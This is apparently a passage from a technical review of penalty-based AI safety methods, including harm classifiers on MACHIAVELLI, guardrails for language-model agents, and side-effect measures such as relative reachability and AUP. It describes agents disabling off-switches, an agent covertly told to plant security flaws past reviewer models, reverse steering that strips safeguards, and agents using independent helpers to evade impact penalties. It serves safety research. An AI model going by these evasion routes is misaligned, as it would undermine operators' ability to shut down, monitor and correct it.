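The following results are averages over the ten games. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and the other columns are scaled so that random play scores 100.

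| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Penalised in training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Half-weight shaping (α = 0.5) | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Full shaping (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Choosing by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

Penalising the agent in training reduced its score by 2 points from 29.7 and eliminated most of its excess violations. Half-weight shaping reduced total violations only slightly further, but lowered the score by 14 points. Full shaping scored no better than random play, as expected, because the classifier alone then determines every action and its output doesn't depend on points.

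This fits the two-branch example, where the agent earned more when it learned under the penalty than when the penalty applied only when it chose. But the experiment can't show that timing explains the difference, because the agents also differed in their classifiers, how they combined harm with value, and what they had to avoid. The agent penalised in training had to avoid every kind of harm at once, while each shaped agent had to avoid just one. The figure for all violations averages over these separate shaped agents, which is why even an agent with the true labels only got down to 82.

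For all ten types of violation, half-weight shaping scored lower on the violation it targeted than the agent penalised in training did, though the gap for killing was about one point. In a smaller test, Mujtaba and colleagues targeted pairs of violations at half weight. Points fell to 14.1, and the total came to 97.

Another experiment in the paper ran the classifiers in reverse, steering agents towards violations. At α = 0.2, an agent steered away from violations had a total violation score of 106 and earned 19.2 points, while an agent steered towards them had a total of 108 and earned 19.3 points. Almost all of the fall from 162 therefore did not depend on the direction of steering, which makes the total harder to interpret. A likely reason for the fall is that mixing in a second set of probabilities makes play more random, and random play scores 100. Direction did matter for the targeted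 harm at higher weights. At α = 0.8, killing scored 74 when the agent was steered away from it and 144 when the agent was steered towards it.

Reverse steering also undid penalties from training. At α = 0.8, the killing score of the agent penalised in training rose from 102 to 163, about the same as the score of the agent trained only for points. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as useful flexibility for cases where the original training had the wrong target. It also lets anyone who controls the steering remove the safeguard.

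Scores also vary widely between the ten games. The plain agent's killing score of 162, for example, has a standard deviation of 190. The counts cover whole playthroughs, so an agent that takes a longer path has more opportunities to do harm.

### What 90% recall means over a long plan

A detector with 90% recall misses one harmful step in ten on average. If a plan contains ten harmful steps and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For recall r and n harmful steps, the chance is 1 − rⁿ, so keeping it below 5% over ten steps requires a recall of about 99.5%.

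How much a miss matters depends on how the planner applies the penalties. If it sums them over the whole plan, a plan with nine of its ten harmful steps detected still gets a penalty of 9λ, and the planner will probably reject it. If the agent judges each step separately, it will take the missed step. If a single step does all the damage, a detector that misses one harmful step in ten will sometimes let the plan through.

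Errors on similar steps are unlikely to be independent. A detector that misses an unusual kind of theft once may miss it every time. In the extreme case, where the detector catches either all ten steps or none, the chance of missing at least one step falls from 65% to 10%, but any miss leaves the whole plan undetected, with a penalty of zero. A planner that compares many plans will also tend to pick ones whose harm the detector has missed, even if it doesn't deliberately search for the detector's errors.

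A planner needs the detector to work on predicted future steps, which is harder. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on recorded runs of AI agents doing office and household tasks. The models had to predict whether an action, or a later one in the same run, would break a safety rule. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step even though accuracy stayed fairly stable. Most of the recorded actions were harmless, so a model could be right most of the time while missing many harmful ones.

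Some harm can't be found in any single step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses a hand-written list in place of a learned detector. It rates the risk of each tool an AI agent can use as 0 (such as reading a file), 1 (changing a calendar event) or 4 (sending an email). A plan's score is the number of tools it uses plus λ times their total risk, and lower scores are better. The paper acknowledges that these ratings miss tools that are safe alone but dangerous together.

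Adding up the ratings can also favour an irreversible plan. A plan with four medium-risk tools scores 4 + 4λ, while a plan with one irreversible, high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, which is lower, and therefore preferred, at every λ.

*DreamGuard* (2026) is designed to detect harm that builds up over time. Its network keeps a running summary of everything the agent has done and outputs two scores, one for the immediate hazard of the next action and one for the risk accumulated so far. The system can allow the action, block it, or hold it for a more cautious response when the evidence is weak or the risk has built up gradually.

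### Thresholds and false alarms

Lowering the threshold raises recall but also flags more harmless actions. When harm is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. For killing, Mujtaba and colleagues' data contained nearly 100 harmful choices and close to 20,000 harmless ones. On that data, a classifier that caught 90% of the harmful choices and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones would raise about 90 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones.

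Their classifiers did somewhat better than that, but most of their alarms were still false. The average F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), was 24.4%. The F1 and recall figures imply a precision of about 45% for physical harm, 11% for killing, 6% for stealing and 1% for unfairness.

Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because they think a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, which in these games mostly makes the agent more cautious. For a planner, false alarms accumulate over a plan's steps, as misses do. If the detector wrongly flags each harmless step with 10% probability, independently, a harmless ten-step plan has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. With a large λ, the planner may then reject a good plan, or choose between plans largely by which one has fewer false alarms.

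An operator can remove the threshold and subtract λf from an action's value, so that a higher score brings a larger penalty. In the guard example, this would make the agent prefer the bribe to the attack when it can't wait. λf is the expected penalty only if f is an accurate probability, which it rarely is. With λ = 10, an error of 0.1 in f shifts the action's value by one point.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding the threshold lowered severity from 2.42 to 1.90 and raised progress from 3.08% to 3.64%. They conclude that the threshold removes noise from small, meaningless differences in the classifier's output. A better detector may not benefit from a threshold. Qu and colleagues' driving system used averaged collision probabilities without one and still reduced collisions with pedestrians.

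A threshold also discards information about severity. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the moral classifier with a model trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, total severity rose from 1.90 to 2.44, but the part from the worst acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040. An operator who mainly fears the worst outcomes may therefore be better off with a detector that does worse on average.

### Related harms and disputed labels

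Penalising one harm can increase another. In one benchmark scene, the player stands over a wounded man. The agent trained for points snaps his neck, while the shaped agent takes his water and supplies and leaves him alive. This avoids the killing but appears to fit the benchmark's definition of stealing. Across the games, Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, while deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction. They suggest that the alternative to violence in these games is often a milder wrong, such as a lie.

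Overlapping categories can also distort the penalty. In MACHIAVELLI, every killing also counts as physical harm, so an operator who subtracts λ for each type of harm would subtract 2λ for a killing. Doubling the penalty may be reasonable, but it results from how someone defined the categories rather than from a judgement about how bad killing is.

People also disagree about what belongs on the list. MACHIAVELLI counts white lies as deception and has a catch-all category for breaking rules or conventions. Hendrycks and colleagues marked an act if any of five moral traditions would consider it significant, and labelled it immoral if it had a bad aspect, even one that other considerations might outweigh. A lie that saves a life would still be labelled immoral, and an agent that treats the label as a ban won't tell it. They caution that moral norms vary across cultures and over time, and strongly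 discourage using their labels in deployed systems.

Filtering the training data can hide this disagreement. Mujtaba and colleagues left out examples on which the human labellers did not reach a consensus. This makes the data cleaner, but the classifier is not trained on contested cases, where an operator would most need to know how it behaves.

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, raise two more objections to norms learned from data: nobody can check that a network has learned all the important norms, and it may not distinguish legal requirements from manners. In their system, written safety and legal rules determine which actions the agent may take, while learned social norms affect only its reward, through a reputation between 0 and 1 that multiplies any positive reward. Reputation drops immediately after a violation and recovers only gradually with good behaviour. In a traffic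 simulation, agents with only the written rules drove legally but unsociably, while agents with only the learned norms sometimes broke safety rules.

### Language-model agents

Several systems from 2026 apply learned harm scores to agents built on large language models that use software tools, browse websites or write code. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) uses a score similar to the penalised score U − λP. Its network predicts each action's chance of success, cost and risk of a critical error. A fixed formula combines these predictions into a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The paper warns that predictions can be accurate overall and still rank the actions wrongly, because the differences between actions are often small.

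*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) also used MACHIAVELLI, with Anthropic's Claude models. One model rated each available action for usefulness, and five copies of a smaller model rated it on concerns such as harm, honesty and fairness. The penalty was the total difference between those five ratings and the ratings of the safest available action, and the system adjusted λ as it played. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 6.2% but also reduced reward from 54.0 to 39.5. Separate calls to the larger model identified the violations, so the violation rates depend on that model's judgement.

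The penalty reduced the agent's success rate more in a test on real programming problems. Overman and Bayati secretly told the agent to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. Ten smaller models reviewed the code without knowing what to look for. With the target set at 5%, the system let through flawed code on 5.0% of problems, compared with 55.0% without the penalty. But the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, not much above the 12.0% it would have solved by always choosing the most minimal solution. Overman and Bayati add that their method controls a long-run average and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

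*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses a harsher rule to train agents that operate a computer. The reward is the degree of task completion if the agent triggered none of the listed forbidden events, and 0 if it triggered any, so task success can't make up for a detected violation. But failing safely also earns 0, so when an agent can't finish the task safely, the reward gives it no reason to prefer a safe failure to an unsafe success.

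Other systems use the detector as a filter. *SafePred* (2026) predicts the future risks of a computer-using agent's actions and uses these predictions to guide its decisions. The paper reports safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks and, on one of them, task performance 21.4% better than with guardrails that don't look ahead.

Zhao and colleagues found less consistent benefits when they checked every action and sent risky ones back for revision. On office tasks, adherence to safety rules rose for all four agents they tested. On household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for only one of the four.

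They also tested whether the gains came from the content of the predictions. For one agent, the working filter had raised the safety score on office tasks from 76.8 to 85.1. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the score further, to 88.6, but lowered task completion by about 10 points. Inverting the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 and lowered task completion from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets little done breaks few rules, so fewer violations are weak evidence that a detector works unless the same test includes a detector known to be wrong.

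In a further test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with the results of running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs.

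## Penalising side effects without listing them

A harm detector recognises only the kinds of harm its developers thought to label. A robot carrying a box across a room could break a vase, scratch the floor or block a fire exit, and nobody can collect examples of everything a plan might damage. Some researchers therefore penalise change itself. They measure how much a plan alters the world, or the agent's options within it, and subtract that amount from the reward.

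Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that the list of harms would have to grow with the agent's power. A weak agent filters spam by sorting messages, but a very powerful one could also do it by shutting down the internet. They propose a general objective:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ is a penalty weight, like λ in the earlier formulas.

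Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the agent can easily get close to, while R has no limit. Otherwise the agent could accept any amount of impact in exchange for enough extra task success. The delivery robot did something similar when the urgent parcel raised the crowded corridor's score to 27.29, enough to outweigh the penalty at λ = 20. If the operator had capped u at 20, that route would have scored 20 − 6 = 14, and the robot would have gone through the loading bay, which scored 16.89.

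*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that change is a reasonable stand-in for harm if the world is already roughly as people want it. People have arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes approximates the preferences that the operator left out of the reward.

Defining R is harder, because every action has endless consequences and most of them are trivial. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an agent makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then votes differently and swings a close election. They don't count this as high impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close. They suggest choosing millions or even billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the most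 that switching on the agent changes the probability of any combination of these facts.

Nobody could compute this for a real agent. Later researchers replaced the billions of facts with the agent's own abilities, which a program can calculate, at least in a small simulated world.

### Relative reachability

In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

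r − λ d(s; s′)

where s is the state it has reached, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and d measures how far s deviates from s′. The designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately. For now, let the baseline be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

The deviation measure depends on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

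R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ], over all policies,

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γᵣ is a discount factor. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With γᵣ = 1, the length of the journey doesn't matter, and R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever arriving.

A designer could simply penalise the agent for making the baseline hard to reach, using 1 − R(s; s′). But this penalty hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state x:

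d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states.

Suppose a room contains two vases and only their condition matters. The four possible states are both vases intact, only the left intact, only the right intact, and neither intact. With γᵣ = 1, an agent that has broken nothing can reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75.

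The penalty grows with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds less to it. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them makes a share 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.992 for seven broken vases and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, since people value being able to reach some much more than others.

They compared the two measures in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. The agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A longer path pushes the box to one side. Neither push lets the agent restore the starting state exactly, so the simple measure gave both the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shortest path. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer path, because pushing the box into the corner makes many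 more states unreachable and so gets a larger penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the reward for its task. For each auxiliary function Rᵢ, the agent learns action values Qᵢ(s, a), which estimate how much of that reward it could collect if it took action a and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

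PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by it stops the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In an invented example, a factory robot has to fetch a part. Its three auxiliary goals are stacking pallets, keeping the floor clean and sorting tools. If it does nothing, their values are 10, 8 and 6, so SCALE is 24.

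| Action | Auxiliary values | Penalty ÷ SCALE | Task reward | Score at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 8, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route, knocking over paint | 9, 2, 5 | 0.333 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Long route | 9.5, 8, 6.1 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Take the master key first | 15, 13, 11 | 0.625 | 1.1 | 0.68 |

The robot takes the long route because the paint would take away most of its ability to keep the floor clean, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises that loss. The master key would make the robot better at everything, but AUP penalises that too, because AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses.

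The robot never pursues the auxiliary goals, which serve only to measure its abilities. They don't have to include what the operator wants. Spilled paint interferes with many goals that need a clean floor, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few goals will probably protect its ability to pursue others that nobody wrote down. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner said the aim is for the agent to keep its ability to do a range of things without knowing the goal that people may eventually want it to pursue. Overman and Bayati's penalty for language-model agents has a similar structure, but it uses ratings for concerns such as harm instead of the auxiliary values, and the safest available action instead of ∅.

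### Choosing the baseline

Both measures need something to compare the agent's situation with, and each of the obvious choices can make the agent misbehave.

A side-effect penalty can compare the current state with the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can bring it back, so the agent receives a penalty for something it didn't do. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call it interference when the agent prevents changes that other people or natural processes would have caused.

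The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall and break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase stays whole. It can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Undoing the effects of its own actions to bring the world closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

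Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step, as the AUP formula does. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent is penalised once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it.

However, some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. A stepwise baseline that accounts for later effects penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every step on which its task remains complete, so that it wouldn't undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason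 to prevent its own shutdown, because it would keep earning reward after finishing the task. They concluded in 2021 that no existing baseline allowed useful offsetting while preventing harmful offsetting.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a car would not be penalised for spilling coffee on its seats, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that letting go of the wheel may count as the least disruptive option. A designer could use a safer default, such as following the road, but would need to work out a new one for each kind of task.

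### Effects that come later

The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed side effects. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so there is little to penalise. When the vase later breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, which branches off from the previous step, when the vase was already on the belt.

The remedy is to simulate both futures further ahead. The agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for a while, and what would happen if it did nothing from the start, then compares the two. Krakovna and colleagues call these simulations inaction rollouts. They compare the two futures at every later step, discounting later differences, while Turner and colleagues compare them at one later moment, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterwards. A planner with a world model can already do this if its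 predictions stay accurate for long enough.

The size of the penalty can depend heavily on what the agent compares its action with. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its one auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which it remains on. If it disables the switch at once, it can collect 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ = 0.996. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the value of waiting is γ/(1 − γ) = 249. Compared with waiting one step, disabling the switch therefore carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is about 250 if the agent instead compares disabling the switch with waiting until the shutdown has happened.

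### Why AUP penalises gains

Relative reachability penalises losses in the agent's abilities but ignores gains. This lets the agent get better at its assigned task, which an operator would hardly mind, but it also lets the agent disable its off-switch without penalty. Shutdown takes away almost all of an agent's abilities, so an agent that expects to be shut down gains a great deal by disabling the switch. In the factory example, the same rule would raise the score for taking the master key to 1.10, and the robot would take it.

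Penalising gains discourages both, but it also discourages improvements that people want. A robot that repairs a broken lift makes it easier to reach every floor, and AUP penalises this as heavily as damage that lowers the same values by the same amount. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising all differences can obstruct desirable change more than penalising only losses. They also found that penalising gains made offsetting worse. With the inaction baseline, γᵣ = 1 and a penalty on losses only, the relative reachability agent left the rescued vase alone, because taking a vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. When they penalised gains too, the agent put the vase back on the belt.

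An operator who wants the agent to improve something can reward that improvement in the task reward, by enough to outweigh the penalty. This works for improvements the operator has thought of, but the penalty still discourages unexpected ones. Lindner and colleagues argue that a side-effect measure cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones without some information about what people value.

### Tests in small gridworlds

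Turner and colleagues compared these designs in five gridworlds. The agent must reach a goal without:

- pushing a crate into a corner;
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth;
- disabling its off-switch;
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

In the remaining test, the agent had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. Completing the task earned a reward of 1, and causing the side effect took 2 points off a score that the agent never saw. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The AUP agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and, by default, λ = 0.67.

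| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a world model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
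| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests because they check for offsetting and interference, which are faults that a badly designed penalty introduces. Every penalised agent avoided the pacing person. The agent without a world model failed the off-switch test because it could compare only one step of inaction, as in the calculation above.

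Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but the version tested used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. The results in the table therefore reflect these two design choices more than the difference between using reachable states and using auxiliary goals.

In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the off-switch test, by contrast, every agent penalised against a starting-state baseline left the switch alone. The choice of weight may explain the disagreement. Turner and colleagues found that their starting-state agent spared the switch only when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each design and kept the one that did best on the designer's hidden score, which an operator outside the laboratory does not have.

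In the AUP gridworlds, an agent with a penalty weight λ above 1 never reaches the goal. Reaching it ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and PENALTY equals SCALE. The reward for finishing is then 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

In the crate test, about five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. If the agent's abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, it would have needed an enormous number before one happened to work. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that many abilities increase and decrease together. The evidence comes from worlds with a few dozen states and one possible side effect each.

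### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in a world with many more ways to cause damage. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living square survives only if it has two or three. Under these rules, a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent moves around the grid and earns points by creating patterns in marked places or by removing red ones.

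The board also contains green patterns, which are fragile and have no effect on the agent's points. On some boards, devices called spawners keep producing yellow patterns at random. Wainwright and Eckersley measured side effects by comparing how the board looked on average after the agent had acted with how it would have looked without the agent. They used this measure only for testing.

For training, they tried a simple penalty with a starting-state baseline, which charged the agent λ for each square that differed from its original condition. On unchanging boards it helped, at a price. In the removal task, damage to green patterns fell from 0.27 to 0.19 at λ = 1, on a scale where 1 is the most the agent could cause, and the share of the task completed fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The results for the removal task on boards with spawners were very different:

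| λ | Share of task completed | Steps per episode | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the agent spared slightly more of the green patterns but destroyed nearly all of the yellow ones. Each new yellow pattern made the board differ from its starting state, so the agent could recover reward by destroying it. This is large-scale interference, yet measuring only the green patterns would have shown an improvement. At λ = 1.5, the agent left the yellow patterns alone but also did almost none of its task.

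In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit. A penalty weight of just 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to green patterns.

### AUP with one random goal

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in the same world. SafeLife has billions of states, so they couldn't assign a random reward to each one as they had in the gridworlds. Instead, they had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and record what it saw. They then trained a neural network to compress each recorded image into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on its real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

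The penalised agents caused fewer side effects than unpenalised ones in all four tasks. When the task was to create patterns, they caused 27.8% as much damage on simple boards, 63% as much on boards with more green patterns, and 39% as much on boards with spawners. When the task was to remove patterns, they caused about 75% as much. They earned less reward only on the boards with more green patterns, and earned 11% more on the boards with spawners. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have sped up learning there, as reward shaping does.

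They also trained agents with a starting-state penalty. On the removal task and on the boards with more green patterns, these agents caused less damage than the AUP agents but earned less reward. On boards with spawners, they usually earned no reward.

AUP did better there partly because it is lenient towards changes that the agent can reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, then no auxiliary value can differ between those states by more than

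(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.97, a change the agent can undo in one step can shift a value by up to 1, and a change that takes ten steps to undo can shift it by up to about 8.8. An irreversible change can shift it by as much as 33. The agent can therefore push a crate aside for a small penalty, while a starting-state penalty penalises it for every square the crate leaves or enters.

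Turner and colleagues didn't test their agents on the removal task with spawners, the task where the starting-state penalty had backfired, and they counted only damage to green patterns. They tested the agents mainly on their training boards, although the agents also did less damage in a separate test with a new board in every episode. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what they had seen in the gridworlds, and they couldn't explain why. When they raised the final λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

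### Helpers whose power doesn't count

None of the agents in these tests could build or direct another agent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, an online post, argues that AUP may fail for agents that can. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent sets up a helper that acts independently, AUP may not count the helper's abilities, and the penalty can stay low while the helper becomes powerful.

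This works only if the agent gives up some control over the helper. If the helper obeyed every order, its abilities would count towards what the agent could achieve and so raise the penalty. Because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can also keep it low without a helper, by restricting its own later options in ways that don't interfere with its plan.

The post concludes that an agent can use a helper to get around limits on gaining ability, but not limits on losing it. The objection is therefore more serious for AUP, which is meant to stop an agent from becoming too powerful. It is less serious for relative reachability, which is meant to stop the agent from closing off states, because a helper doesn't reopen a state that the agent has closed off.

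One reader of the post considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, but pointed out that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty can't distinguish a person from a helper. Readers also disagreed about whether a robust measure would need detailed knowledge of its environment. One side said it would, much as people use complicated rules to decide whether parents are responsible for a vase that their child breaks. The other side replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that impact has nothing to do with responsibility. The SafeLife results support the claim about complex environments, but they provide little evidence about helpers, because SafeLife has none.

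Another option is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal and penalise only gains in its ability to do that task. An agent usually seeks power because power helps with its task, so this penalty targets gains in power more directly. But breaking a vase rarely makes an agent better at its task, so the penalty would no longer protect the vase. The agent could also still restrict itself to keep its measured ability low.

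### Side effects that the world model misses

A planner can penalise only the changes it predicts. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe two ways a learned world model can miss a side effect. It may be unable to represent the side effect, or it may wrongly rule it out. In either case, the model may predict the same state for a plan that breaks a vase and a plan that goes around it, and relative reachability and AUP then give both plans the same penalty. This problem did not arise in the gridworld experiments because their planning agents had perfect models.

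The problem is likely to affect TD-MPC planners, since their latent states omit whatever doesn't help predict reward. An auxiliary goal involving vases would give the model a reason to represent them, but someone would have to think of vases first, which these methods were meant to make unnecessary. Randomly chosen goals help only if they depend on the raw observations, as the one in SafeLife did, rather than on a latent state that already omits the vase.

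Klassen and colleagues also suggest that a sufficiently detailed learned model may predict side effects its users never considered. In an example from their earlier work, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The model includes the oil, so a planner can look for a plan that keeps the animals' goals within reach, such as by having the truck clean up a few squares. This approach considers what others can do, whereas AUP would consider only the truck's abilities, which the oil may hardly affect. However, the researchers wrote this model by hand and included the oil deliberately.

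They recommend that developers train models to predict more of an action's effects than its task requires. But Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes almost everything, so an agent that predicts these changes accurately will incur a large penalty for every action except doing nothing. If the operator lowers the penalty weight λ until the agent acts again, the penalty may become too weak to prevent real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world more coarsely, so that trivial differences disappear, but the operator may not be able to choose the level of detail if the planner learns its own representation.

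## How heavy the penalty must be

In their gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight λ and kept the one that did best on a hidden score. An operator without such a score has to set λ some other way. If an unsafe action always ends in harm, the operator can calculate a penalty that is large enough in every case. Otherwise, the operator can decide how much harm is tolerable and let an algorithm adjust λ during training or while the agent is running.

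### A penalty large enough for the worst case

Before a car hits a pedestrian, it may already be going too fast to avoid the collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state like this irrecoverable. The operator lists only the unsafe states, such as collisions, and doesn't need to know which states are irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues assume that the agent will reach an unsafe state within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable one, whatever it does. For the car, H* is about the time it takes to brake to a stop. They also assume a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

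They then change the task so that an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. An unsafe action can earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps and −C from then on. Its discounted total is therefore at most

[r_max (1 − γ^H*) − C γ^H*] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can avoid harm forever, so the action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward. The safe action is certain to score higher if

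C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

If C is above this threshold, the best policy takes a safe action whenever there is one. The table gives the threshold when rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99.

| H* | C must exceed | Total penalty at the moment of harm, C/(1 − γ) | Most reward the agent can collect before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 63.4 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 | 99.3 |

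The first two values of C look small because the agent incurs C at every later step, which makes the total penalty 100 times C. When the agent chooses its action, the penalty is still H* steps away, so it must be large enough to cancel the reward collected in the meantime even after discounting. Over 500 steps, discounting shrinks the penalty to 0.66% of its size, so cancelling a reward of 99 takes a penalty of about 15,100.

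The threshold also depends on where the reward scale starts. If rewards run from −1 to 0, C must exceed 1.11 when H* = 10. With C = 0.11, crashing could be the better choice, because a crashed agent would lose 0.11 per step while a safe one might lose 1.

Thomas and colleagues extend their proof to an imperfect world model. The extended proof requires the model to predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent to plan for the worst of them. It doesn't cover the algorithm they tested, which averages over several models instead because planning for the worst seemed to hold back exploration.

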